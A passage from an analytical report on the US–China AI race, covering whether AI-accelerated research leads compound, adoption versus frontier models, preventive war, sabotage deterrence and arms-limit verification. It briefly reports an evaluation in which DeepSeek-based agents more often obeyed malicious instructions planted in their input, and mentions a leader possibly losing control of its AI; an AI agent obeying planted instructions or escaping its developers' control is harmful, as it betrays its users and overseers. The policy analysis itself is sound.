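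The group tried several methods. A straight-line extrapolation of the recent improvement in models' research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the growth in how much staff say AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. The group's full model gave February 2027 when restricted to runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and a later date when the runs also had to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

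These methods depend partly on the findings at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their forecast, so if Tadepalli is right about AI's share, the forecast loses some of its support. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November. Such a surprise could mean that the model was badly wrong or that the new estimate is too high.

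Reaching that point soon would not necessarily give any company a long lead. If the three American leaders all reach it within a few weeks, progress at the frontier could accelerate enormously without any of them pulling far ahead. Lifland and colleagues warn that if such a system arrives soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

### What could stop a lead from compounding

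A developer with a great many AI researchers may not have enough chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, a developer would need about 3.5 times as much research labour to double its speed, and more than 12 times as much to quadruple it. A leader in this position that added a large number of AI researchers would still accelerate, but by a much smaller factor than its research labour grew.

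Having fewer chips would slow a follower more if AI did the research, though. If a follower has as many human researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute, the equation gives it about 35 percent of the leader's speed. If AI does all the research, the number of researchers also depends on chips. The follower then has a tenth of the labour as well as a tenth of the compute, and its speed drops to 10 percent of the leader's. Epoch AI argued in April 2026, without this arithmetic, that leading companies can run more of the best AIs on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of compute stayed the same.

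If copying closes a tenth of the gap each month, the drop from 35 to 10 percent lengthens the settled lag in the earlier formula from six and a half months to nine. That increase is noticeable, but it does not make the lead permanent. An AI-driven lead would last for years only if the leader stopped most of the spillover.

Diminishing returns could also slow the leader if *r* is below 1 or good ideas run out. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's findings at Anthropic as no observed bottlenecks and no strong diminishing returns. This supports expecting acceleration over the next year, but a year of fast progress at one company can't show how long it will continue.

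Competitors can use many of the same models as the leader for their research. When OpenAI sells a better coding agent, Google's engineers and a startup in Beijing may be able to use it too, though the startup would probably need a reseller. Open-weight models are available to everyone. The leader's advantage from using AI in research then comes only from the difference between its best internal model and the best one its rivals can use.

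A leading developer may be able to afford far more AI help with research than its followers. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. If DeepSeek bought the same amount of AI at list prices, it would therefore spend three to six times a junior researcher's pay on each person's AI, while OpenAI pays only the cost of running its own model. DeepSeek could use its own cheaper models, but they would be several months behind.

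A leader can also keep its best model for internal use, as Anthropic did for a time with Mythos Preview. At METR's current doubling time, a two-month head start gives its researchers a model that can do tasks about 1.5 times as long as rivals' models can. Withholding the model also reduces spillover if no competitor sells something similar. Halving the rate of copying would double the lag, a far bigger effect than that of AI labour above.

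### Telling a compounding lead from a faster race

If leads compound, the leading developer should speed up more than its rivals, and its lead should grow in months as well as in capability. If AI speeds everyone up about equally, the leader's advantage in capability will grow, but its lead in months will stay about the same.

The public evidence from late 2026 looks more like a faster race than a compounding lead. Chinese models still trailed by six to seven months on hacking benchmarks in October, and the three American leaders were nearly level on the ECI. But published scores would not show the early stages of a compounding lead if the leader kept its best models internal.

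To detect compounding, an outside tester would need to run the same unpublished tests on several developers' internal models every few months, and record when each developer finished and released each model. Steady lags in finishing dates would count strongly against compounding. Lags that grew for followers with few chips, but not among the American leaders, would suggest that compute was responsible. If the leading developer also pulled away from rivals with similar compute, that would be much better evidence that the lead itself was speeding up its progress.

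It would also help to know how much compute each company uses for experiments, since that is what METR and Tadepalli disagree about. A company could learn more by giving a new model to half its research teams a month before the others and comparing their progress. Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research could provide a rough before-and-after comparison, though two weeks is a short time to notice a change in projects that take months.

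## Whether wide adoption matters more than the best model

Most of what a country could gain from AI depends on people using it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that, over the long run, national power has depended more on using a major technology widely than on inventing it first. If that holds for AI, a lead of a few months in models may matter less than how quickly firms and governments adopt ordinary models.

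### Ding's theory

Ding's GPT diffusion theory is about general-purpose technologies (GPTs, unrelated to OpenAI's models), such as steam power, electricity and the computer. They have uses in nearly every industry, keep improving for decades, and bring their full benefits only once firms have changed how they work. Ding thinks the large gains come late, in small amounts from a great many industries, and go to whichever country has spread the technology most widely. Older accounts concentrated on leading sectors. They held that a country pulls ahead much earlier, by dominating a fast-growing new industry and earning monopoly profits, as Britain did with cotton textiles.

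A country's skill infrastructure lets it adopt a technology widely. This infrastructure is the schools, training and professional bodies that turn out large numbers of competent engineers. One inventor can show that a machine works, but each factory needs somebody who can choose the right machine, adapt it and keep it running. Common standards help too, because an engineer who has learned on one firm's equipment can then work on another's.

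From about 1870 to 1914, Germany had excellent scientists and came to make most of the world's synthetic dyes, the high technology of the day. Yet the United States became the leading industrial economy. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, which cut metal so precisely that parts became interchangeable. American gunmakers used them early, followed by makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. The United States trained a great many practical mechanical engineers, though it was not ahead in advanced engineering research. Some of them studied at colleges that Congress had supported with land grants since 1862. American engineers also agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts.

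The United States also had more land and people than Germany or Britain, and a huge domestic market, so it might have come out ahead anyway. Japan's challenge in the 1980s is a useful second case because that explanation is weaker there. Japan did very well in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States spread computing more widely through its economy and stayed ahead. The theory still rests on only three industrial revolutions, and it applies to AI only if AI turns out to be the same kind of technology.

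### When a rival's model is nearly as good

If a fraction *s* of workers use AI, and it raises each user's output by a fraction *g*, the economy's output rises by roughly *s* × *g*. Suppose the leader's model raises a user's output by 12 percent and a third of the leader's workers use it. The leader's output then rises by 4 percent. If a follower's older model raises a user's output by only 10 percent, but half of the follower's workers use it, the follower's output rises by 5 percent.

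Faster adoption can also overcome a head start. If one country raises its share of users by 5 percentage points a year, and another starts seven months later but raises its share by 6, the second catches up three and a half years after the first began. Seven months is about the average Chinese lag since 2023, and AI is generally expected to take at least several years to spread through an economy.

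Users seem willing to change models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites 2025 data from Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several developers. The most-used model on Cursor changed nearly every month. Programmers probably switch more readily than hospitals or banks, but the data support treating models as interchangeable in at least one large market.

Companies change much more slowly than their software does. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will set the pace at which AI transforms society. They call AI transformative and want institutions reformed to cope with it. Two of them had already pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the gains from electricity took decades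 to arrive because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) writes that executives at companies that have adopted AI aggressively report that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive. They say this has caused political infighting, because the teams do the work of whole departments without asking them. Mollick adds that a company with 10,000 AI users simply has 10,000 private accounts. The executives' reports are anecdotes rather than measurements, and a hundredfold gain is hard to believe outside a few kinds of project. The infighting they describe is plausible, though, and a better model would probably make it worse.

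### Who uses AI

The broadest international comparison is Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. The table also includes second-quarter figures from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), and the figure for China from The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026).

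| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | Second half of 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| China | | 16.4% | |
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The United States builds most of the best models but ranks 21st in AI adoption. The headline of MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) is misleading because only the American rank stalled. The share of people in the United States using AI rose by 1.7 percentage points in the second quarter, faster than it rose worldwide.

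Microsoft's figure for China deserves little trust. Microsoft starts from activity on its own products, such as Windows and Bing, and adjusts for device and internet access in each country. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in parts of China. The China Internet Network Information Center, which surveys internet users, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or about 37 percent of the population. The two organisations measure different things, but the gap is large enough that either the United States or China could have the higher share of users. China almost certainly has more users in total, since even Microsoft's low figure implies about 160 million, compared with roughly 70 million in the United States.

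All these estimates count users, so somebody who asks a chatbot one question in three months counts as much as a programmer who runs agents all day. Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer to measuring how much people use AI. It divides a country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the world's working-age population. In the September 2025 edition, Americans used Claude about 3.6 times as much as their share of that population would predict. But the index covers only one company's product, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the index cannot show how the United States compares with China, which is the comparison that matters most here.

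A survey probably measures AI use at work better than chat logs do. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of American workers about their jobs and the tasks they use AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. People with nearly the same job and access to the same models therefore differ a great deal in whether they use them, and model quality can't easily explain that difference.

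Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier, but a firm counts even if only one department uses one tool. Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026) reports that in Microsoft's worker survey, 58 percent of AI users worldwide said they were producing work they could not have produced a year before, but only 26 percent thought their leaders were clearly aligned on AI. In Singapore, which ranks second in the world for AI use, only 24 percent thought so, which shows that AI use can be widespread in a country even when many employers have no agreed plan for it.

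Government use is the hardest to compare, because agencies announce what they have bought or installed more readily than how much they use it. In 2025 American federal agencies could get ChatGPT for a dollar a year, and a district of Shenzhen said it had deployed 70 "AI employees" based on DeepSeek's model. Neither example shows whether officials now make decisions faster or better.

Software is the main exception to slow adoption. Microsoft reports that programmers uploaded code to GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, up from 213 million a year earlier. Proposed code changes associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. Uploads measure activity rather than useful software, but programmers have taken up agents faster than factories adopted electricity. Unlike people in most other jobs, a programmer can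 start using an agent without anyone else's cooperation and can often test the result immediately.

Better frontier models also bring in users. South Korean use rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025 after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. Use in Japan also grew after models improved in Japanese. On one broad test of knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 50 percent of questions correctly in Japanese and 70 percent in English, while GPT-4o answered 80 and 89 percent. A model can attract these users without staying ahead of its rivals if it is good enough in Japanese, and a follower can reach that level some months later.

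### AI Plus and cheap models

China has made adoption a national target. Its "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council announced in August 2025, aims for "penetration" of AI agents and new kinds of smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The policy covers industry, scientific research, consumer goods, public services and government. *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who says China "is running a different kind of race" from the American pursuit of breakthroughs.

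A country can meet a target of this kind without getting much use out of AI. If every new phone comes with an AI assistant, penetration will be high whether or not owners find it useful, and a ministry can order hospitals to install a model much more easily than it can persuade doctors to rely on one. Ding thought the United States was better placed than China to spread AI because its computer scientists and AI specialists work across more of the economy, while Chinese policy concentrated on leading sectors. AI Plus looks like an attempt to correct that narrow focus. Its success would show up in Chinese firms' productivity, but a little over a year is too soon to tell.

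China's other advantage is cheap open-weight models. A firm can adapt one to its own work without sending data abroad or worrying that a foreign supplier will cut it off. Microsoft (2026) found that DeepSeek was most popular in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and was spreading quickly in Africa with help from partners such as Huawei. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

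A low price per token does not guarantee a low price per task. In the same evaluation, one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best to reach similar performance. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were also 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were given, a risk for any company that lets an agent read its email. These results come from a US government laboratory and cover models that DeepSeek has since replaced, so they are a reason to test its current models but not to dismiss them.

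The use of Chinese models abroad also falls outside Ding's theory, which is about what a country does with a technology at home. When a Kenyan bank runs DeepSeek on its own servers, Kenya gets the productivity gains and DeepSeek may earn nothing. China gains influence, some business for Huawei and perhaps a generation of programmers used to Chinese tools, all of which could be valuable.

The United States has better domestic infrastructure than China for adopting AI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, while Chinese firms' relatively low use of cloud computing makes it harder to deploy and upgrade AI on a large scale. A company that already keeps its data and programs in a cloud can often add a model with little trouble, whereas one that runs its own ageing servers has to update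 or replace them first.

### What a few months at the frontier can buy

The argument that wide adoption matters more than the best model is weakest where a small group can benefit from a model immediately. A hacking team needs only a good model, enough chips to run it and a target with an unfixed flaw, whether or not the rest of the country has adopted AI. Open-weight models trail by six or seven months at hacking, which is long enough for an intelligence agency to break into many networks. China's government evidently takes the danger seriously. ABC News reports that its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT in September when warning that AI makes it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons.

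Defence against cyberattacks depends on both having the best model and adopting it widely. The best model may find a flaw first, but the country is safer only after thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies have installed the patch. If its utilities are slow to do so, a country could remain poorly defended even though its government has the best model and can use it to attack others effectively.

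AI research is another case where a few thousand people can use the newest model immediately. If their work makes the lead compound, which public evidence does not yet show, the months before a model goes on sale could matter more than years of gradual adoption elsewhere.

Compute limits adoption as well as invention. Suppose China had a fifth of America's computing power for running models. It has more than four times as many people of working age, so it would have about 1/22 as much computing power for each of them. That might be enough for everybody to ask a chatbot questions, but not to give each office worker an agent that runs all day. The shortage would delay access to a given ability rather than prevent it permanently, because the cost of that ability keeps falling. If the cost fell fifty-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for prices, a 22-fold disadvantage would amount to a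 delay of nine or ten months. If it fell tenfold a year, the delay would be about 16 months. Either way, China would have to rely on older or smaller models for mass use, and the delay in what most people can use would be longer than the lag between the two countries' best models.

A more radical objection is that AI might remove the organisational bottleneck. An agent that could do a whole job, or manage other agents doing it, would not need a company to retrain its staff. Entrepreneurs could build new firms around such agents and take customers from the old ones. Kapoor and colleagues say many AI chief executives believe superintelligence will sweep such obstacles aside, and call this belief technological determinism. Mollick's tiny teams are weak evidence for it, since they became productive before their companies had reorganised. But legal and sales departments then slowed them down,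 and a new firm would still have to deal with regulators, customers and courts that work at human speed. For the next few years, it seems safer to expect slow organisations to hold back adoption in most of the economy, though this forecast is most likely to be wrong in software.

On this evidence, productivity and the tax revenue that pays for armed forces depend mainly on adoption, and a country could trail by several months in models without losing much of either. Hacking and espionage depend far more on having the best model, as does a developer's ability to charge a premium. Armed forces need both the best models and wide adoption. They may want the best available model for finding targets or breaking codes, but supply, maintenance and planning involve hundreds of thousands of people, who must learn to work with AI before a better model is much use to them.

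## Short leads, preventive war and coercion

A lead in AI could affect war and peace before anybody uses it, because rivals have to guess what the leader will do with it later. A government can wait if it expects to catch up soon, but if it expects to fall permanently behind, it may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning, which political scientists call preventive war.

### Why a bargain may fail

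In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments might fight even though some peaceful settlement should always leave both sides better off. War destroys things that both sides value, so if one side has a 70 percent chance of winning, for example, the two could split whatever they are disputing 70–30 and avoid the destruction. The first reason they might fight anyway is that each side has secrets about its strength and a motive to bluff. The second is the commitment problem. A rising state may offer generous terms today, but it will have reason to demand more once it is stronger, and nobody can force it to keep its word.

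The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans at the expense of Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon argues that the promise wasn't worth proposing because it so obviously couldn't be enforced. He thinks this made Germany much more willing to risk war, though it didn't cause the war by itself.

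*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that a shift in power has to be large and fast to cause preventive war. A rising state can try to buy off its rival, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less than it could later win by fighting. If the rising state's prospects in a war are about to improve by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace, no credible offer is big enough.

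### A worked example

Suppose states A and B divide a stake worth 1 in each of ten periods, and each normally gets a share equal to its chance of winning a war. If they fight, the winner takes the whole stake in every remaining period, but the war reduces each side's payoff by 1. A has a 0.7 chance of winning, so by fighting now it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

If A's odds are about to fall to 0.4 for good, A fights, because peace would give it only 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6 even if B handed over the whole stake in the first period. B could promise A more than its odds justify in later periods, but nobody would believe a promise that left B with less than the 0.6 × 9 − 1 = 4.4 it could get by going to war in the second period. That leaves at most 5.6 for A, which is still below the 6 it would get by fighting now.

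Suppose A's odds fall to 0.4 in the second period only. If nobody attacks, A gets 9 × 0.7 + 0.4 = 6.7, which is more than it would get by fighting. But B would do better to attack in the second period, when it can expect 4.4 from war and at most 3.4 from peace (the whole stake in that period and 0.3 in each of the last eight). A expects this attack, and waiting for it would leave A with at most 3.6, so A fights in the first period.

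| Situation | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| A, before its odds fall for good | 6 | at most 4.6 |
| A, before a one-period fall, if B will not attack | 6 | 6.7 |
| B, during its one-period lead | 4.4 | at most 3.4 |
| A, before a one-period fall, if B will attack | 6 | at most 3.6, since B then starts the war |
| A, if B's lead ends before it affects the odds | 6 | 7 |

In the last row, B has better technology for one period but cannot deploy it in time, so A's odds never change and A keeps the peace. Short leads calm rivals only if they end before anyone can use them to gain a military advantage.

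It is less certain that B would be tempted to attack than the table suggests. If A promised B everything beyond what A could win by fighting later, peace would be worth 4.4 to B, the same as war. The result also depends on war doing fairly little damage. If war reduced each side's payoff by 3 instead of 1, A would expect 4 from fighting and B would expect 2.4 from attacking during its lead. Both could then do better by keeping the peace.

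Nuclear weapons make the losses from a war between great powers far greater than that, which is the best reason to expect peace even when power shifts. The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito objected that a technical breakthrough may leave a rival unable to retaliate. In the example, this would reduce the attacker's losses as well as improve its odds, so one short lead could remove the main deterrent to an attack.

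### Just before superiority changes hands

Huntington expected the danger of war to rise just before one side overtakes the other. When Germany began building a large navy in 1898, its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, foresaw a "danger zone" in which Britain might destroy the German fleet before it could defend itself. Some senior British figures talked about doing this, though the government never seriously considered it. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 was partly preventive, since a huge American building programme was about to end Japanese naval superiority in the western Pacific. In 1956 Israel attacked Egypt as Soviet arms were beginning to change the balance between the two countries.

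Huntington saw another danger after the lead changes hands. A state that has been overtaken may begin a frantic effort to recover, and the new leader may then risk war while it still has the advantage. B is in the new leader's position during its one good period.

If danger peaks whenever superiority is about to change hands, rapid invention should produce many dangerous moments, which is hard to reconcile with his view that races driven by invention are comparatively safe. He was optimistic partly because new weapons took a long time to produce, and AI may shorten that delay.

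He also suggested that a state that stopped inventing and put its resources into making more of its existing weapons would probably be preparing for war soon. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a government that moved chips from training new models to running huge numbers of copies of a current one for its armed forces. Outsiders would find this hard to see, and a company short of chips to serve its customers might make a similar shift for commercial reasons.

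### How soon a model becomes a weapon

A model that is good at hacking can start looking for flaws in widely used software on the day its training ends. An attack on a particular military network takes longer, because the attackers have to get in, learn how the network works and stay hidden until they want to act. There are few public figures for how long this takes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare even in wars involving leading cyber powers, and that it seems hard to cause severe damage to a chosen target. But they wrote in 2025, before the big improvements in models' hacking ability in 2026.

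Access to a network can also outlast the lead that made it possible. If a state plants hidden software in its rival's networks in the second month of a seven-month lead, the software may still be there a year later, when the rival's models are just as good. The rival's new models might find it, but the rival cannot be sure they have found everything. So short leads are probably least reassuring in hacking.

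They are much more reassuring for weapons that a factory has to build. Suppose a new missile takes five years to develop and the planned force takes three more to produce, and the follower is seven months behind throughout. When the follower produces its first missile, the leader has about a fifth of its planned force. That is an advantage, but the follower has had years to anticipate it and prepare. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 paper by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who used the history of general-purpose technologies to argue that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength will still depend mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones.

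Software for existing weapons falls in between. An army that already has 100,000 drones could install a better targeting model on all of them without building new hardware, so the delay would come from testing the model and training the operators. A government in a hurry could shorten both. The time between design and military use might then fall from years to months, which is about as long as the leads last.

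### Is a decisive lead attainable?

The strongest fears are about a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that very advanced AI might give this advantage over a rival with today's AI, but they doubt it would over a rival only slightly behind. If AI ability came in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

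If progress became fast enough, though, a follower only months behind could be at level 15. But the leader could use its advantage only if it kept control of its own AI, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very rapid progress makes this less likely. If it lost control, its rivals would still have reason to worry.

A lead would be decisive against a nuclear power only if it also prevented retaliation. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also cite a later essay in which Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even against an AI far cleverer than people. Fearon's argument seems more likely to hold for the next few years, because a first strike or a defence has to work almost perfectly when a few missiles are enough to retaliate. But a government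 might act on its fear of a first strike even if the fear was unfounded.

A large advantage from attacking first can make peace impossible to maintain. Suppose a state wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.4 if its rival does, and each side loses a tenth of the stake's value by fighting. Attacking first raises the state's chance of winning by 0.3, which is more than the combined loss of 0.2, so any division of the stake leaves at least one side better off attacking. Powell treats this as another sudden shift in power, because a state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to attack first. Fearon doubts that this logic often causes wars by itself. Many leaders in July 1914 believed in attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then.

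Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use a simple game to ask whether a state should race for a decisive lead. In the usual argument for racing, a state whose rival holds back gets a payoff of 4 for racing and 3 for holding back. They cut the 4 to 3 because a decisive lead is uncertain, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with their numbers, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Their case against racing therefore depends on their further claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

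### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes using threats to stop such a race. It calls the arrangement mutually assured AI malfunction (MAIM). As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain it, a state that saw a rival heading for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could respond with covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. If every major power expected such a response, none would try to build superintelligence.

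The idea addresses the commitment problem. Fearon notes that a declining state would not need to fight now if it could commit to fighting later rather than giving in to bigger demands. A standing ability to wreck the rival's AI project would serve the same purpose with smaller losses, because the declining state could wait and see whether it needed to act.

The threat has to keep working, however, and *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, 2025) argues that it probably would not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect important AI projects to become much harder to sabotage, partly because large numbers of AI agents could find and fix their security flaws. Missiles might then be the only option left. A government that destroyed a site because it wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous model there could start a nuclear crisis. Deterrence also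 requires each side to know what would provoke an attack, and superintelligence is harder to define than a missile launch.

Sabotage might not delay a project for long either. The computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling, and developers may learn to spread training over many small sites, so an attacker would have to keep finding new targets.

A follower that makes most of its progress by copying the leader has another reason to hesitate before sabotaging it, because stopping the leader would also slow the follower. Theft would let the follower catch up without losing the source of its next improvement, and would be much less likely to start a war. Sabotage makes more sense for a rival that thinks copying will no longer be enough.

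Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a temporary halt could give governments and researchers time to reduce the dangers of AI, but they cannot say whether deterrence or racing carries the greater risk of nuclear war. Their uncertainty seems justified, and it makes sabotage hard to recommend as a routine policy while leads are short. A pause that each side could verify would remove much of the need for sabotage.

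### Would either country attack?

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two reasons to the period before one state builds superintelligence. It concludes that both, especially commitment problems, add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, citing a 2025 working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a state might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself explosively.

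The doubts are more persuasive for now. Chinese developers have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so Beijing has good reason to expect them to reach today's American abilities fairly soon. Preventive motives seem more likely to worsen an existing dispute than to start a war over a data centre.

Fearon describes how bargaining over sources of power is difficult because each concession strengthens the other side for the next round. Taiwan is the obvious example, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Powell explains that war need not follow if states can make many small concessions, each with little effect on the balance of power. Washington can do this with chip exports by changing how many chips it allows and how powerful they are, but nobody could transfer control of Taiwan's chip factories in such small steps.

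### Coercion without war

A leader can try to exploit its advantage without fighting. In the worked example, B's one-period lead lets it demand 0.6 of the stake instead of 0.3, a gain of 0.3. A permanent lead from the second period would give it 0.3 more in each of nine periods, or 2.7 in total. A short lead is therefore much less useful for coercion, and the target may be able to stall until it ends. To gain more from a short lead, the leader would have to demand something hard to take back, such as territory, and the target is most likely to resist such demands.

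Another disadvantage of cyber weapons for coercion is that the leader may have to show what they can do to make a threat believable, and the target can then repair the flaw. Japan had a similar problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake by explaining its plans, because this would have made the plans less likely to work. Similarly, a government with a much better secret model may find it more useful for a surprise attack than for bargaining.

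Secrecy could also cause a war that neither side would have chosen with better information. Rendall and colleagues note that one side might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win. When new models appear every few months, even an accurate estimate of the balance soon goes out of date.

A leader could instead threaten to cut off a country's access to its models. The American order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly access can end, although Washington did not issue it to extract concessions from another country. Most foreign customers had a reasonable substitute because GPT-5.5 was still on sale. As long as rivals are only months behind, a cutoff will mainly cause inconvenience, unless a country's businesses depend too heavily on one supplier to switch quickly.

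### If the lead grows

A rival that expects the lead to compound can no longer solve its problem by waiting. It is in the same position as A in the first version of the example, and even a few months' lead may frighten it if it thinks those months will decide everything that follows. The public evidence does not yet show AI leads compounding, but a government might act on a forecast that they will.

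The speed of the change matters as well as its final size. In the example, A's sudden fall from 0.7 to 0.4 raises what B could get from war from 2 to 4.4. That 2.4 increase exceeds the 2 that the two sides together save by avoiding war, so by Powell's test no credible bargain is possible. If A's odds instead fall to 0.6, then 0.5, then 0.4, what B could get from war rises by at most 0.6 in any one period. B can then persuade A not to fight by sharing enough of what peace saves.

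If progress speeds up sharply near the end, as it does in Gan's calibration, a compounding lead might look harmless for a long time and then change the balance too quickly for this kind of bargaining. The most dangerous time would probably be shortly before the speed-up, if the rival could see it coming and still thought an attack would work.

One traditional remedy is to share the source of the new strength. Fearon notes that European states which gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. A leading AI power could share a model fairly easily, but it would be much harder to give up the chips needed to run the model widely and build the next one. Sharing the model would also spread any dangerous abilities it had.

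Distillation and theft already provide some of this compensation without the leader's consent. Stopping them may protect the leader's advantage but also give its rival more reason to fear that the advantage will become permanent. Export controls have the same drawback if they extend a lead from months to years. A longer lead may be worth some added risk, but governments should weigh that risk when considering either policy.

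## Setting arms limits when capabilities keep moving

Rivals who both fear where a race is heading can agree to limit it. Huntington found that successful agreements, those that lasted about five years or more, generally limited the quantity of arms. A government can control how many ships it builds much more easily than what scientists discover.

He also found narrow agreements easier to reach than broad ones, especially when they covered weapons that no longer mattered much. The Washington agreements of 1922 limited only the largest warships, and many Americans already thought battleships obsolete. Britain and Germany failed to agree on the relative size of their navies before 1914, but managed it in 1935 because air power had become more important to the balance between them.

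Arms limits close off one kind of competition and push states into others, so they rarely disarm anyone. At The Hague in 1899, Russia proposed freezing military budgets for five years. Germany objected that a freeze would not stop Russia from building strategic railways to its western border.

Huntington welcomed the way limits on the number of weapons push rivalry into invention, which he thought less likely to end in war. With AI, invention is a large part of what people want to limit. The obvious quantity to cap is compute, but a developer that can't get more compute has a strong reason to look for algorithms that do more with what it has. The cap would still slow the developer, since finding better algorithms takes experiments that need compute, but it would restrain capabilities less each year.

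### What to count

| Limit on | What inspectors count | Who could check | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train a model | A regulator auditing developers' records | Better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations |
| Chips and data centres | AI chips and where they are | Inspectors, cameras, devices on the chips | Newer chips do more, and so do better algorithms |
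| Tested capabilities | Scores on tests of hacking, for example | Government institutes such as CAISI and AISI | Tests leak or become too easy, and new tools improve old models |
| Pace of progress | Yearly growth in compute or test scores | Both countries, with access to internal models | The yardstick wears out in the same ways |
| A full pause | Any training that would advance the frontier | Inspectors at every large data centre | Growing compute makes a secret restart faster |

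Most proposals start with compute, because frontier models need so much of it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising things to verify, either by controlling where chips go or by changing how they are designed. The simplest method needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Alternatively, chips could report their own location, which would spare governments some of the visits.

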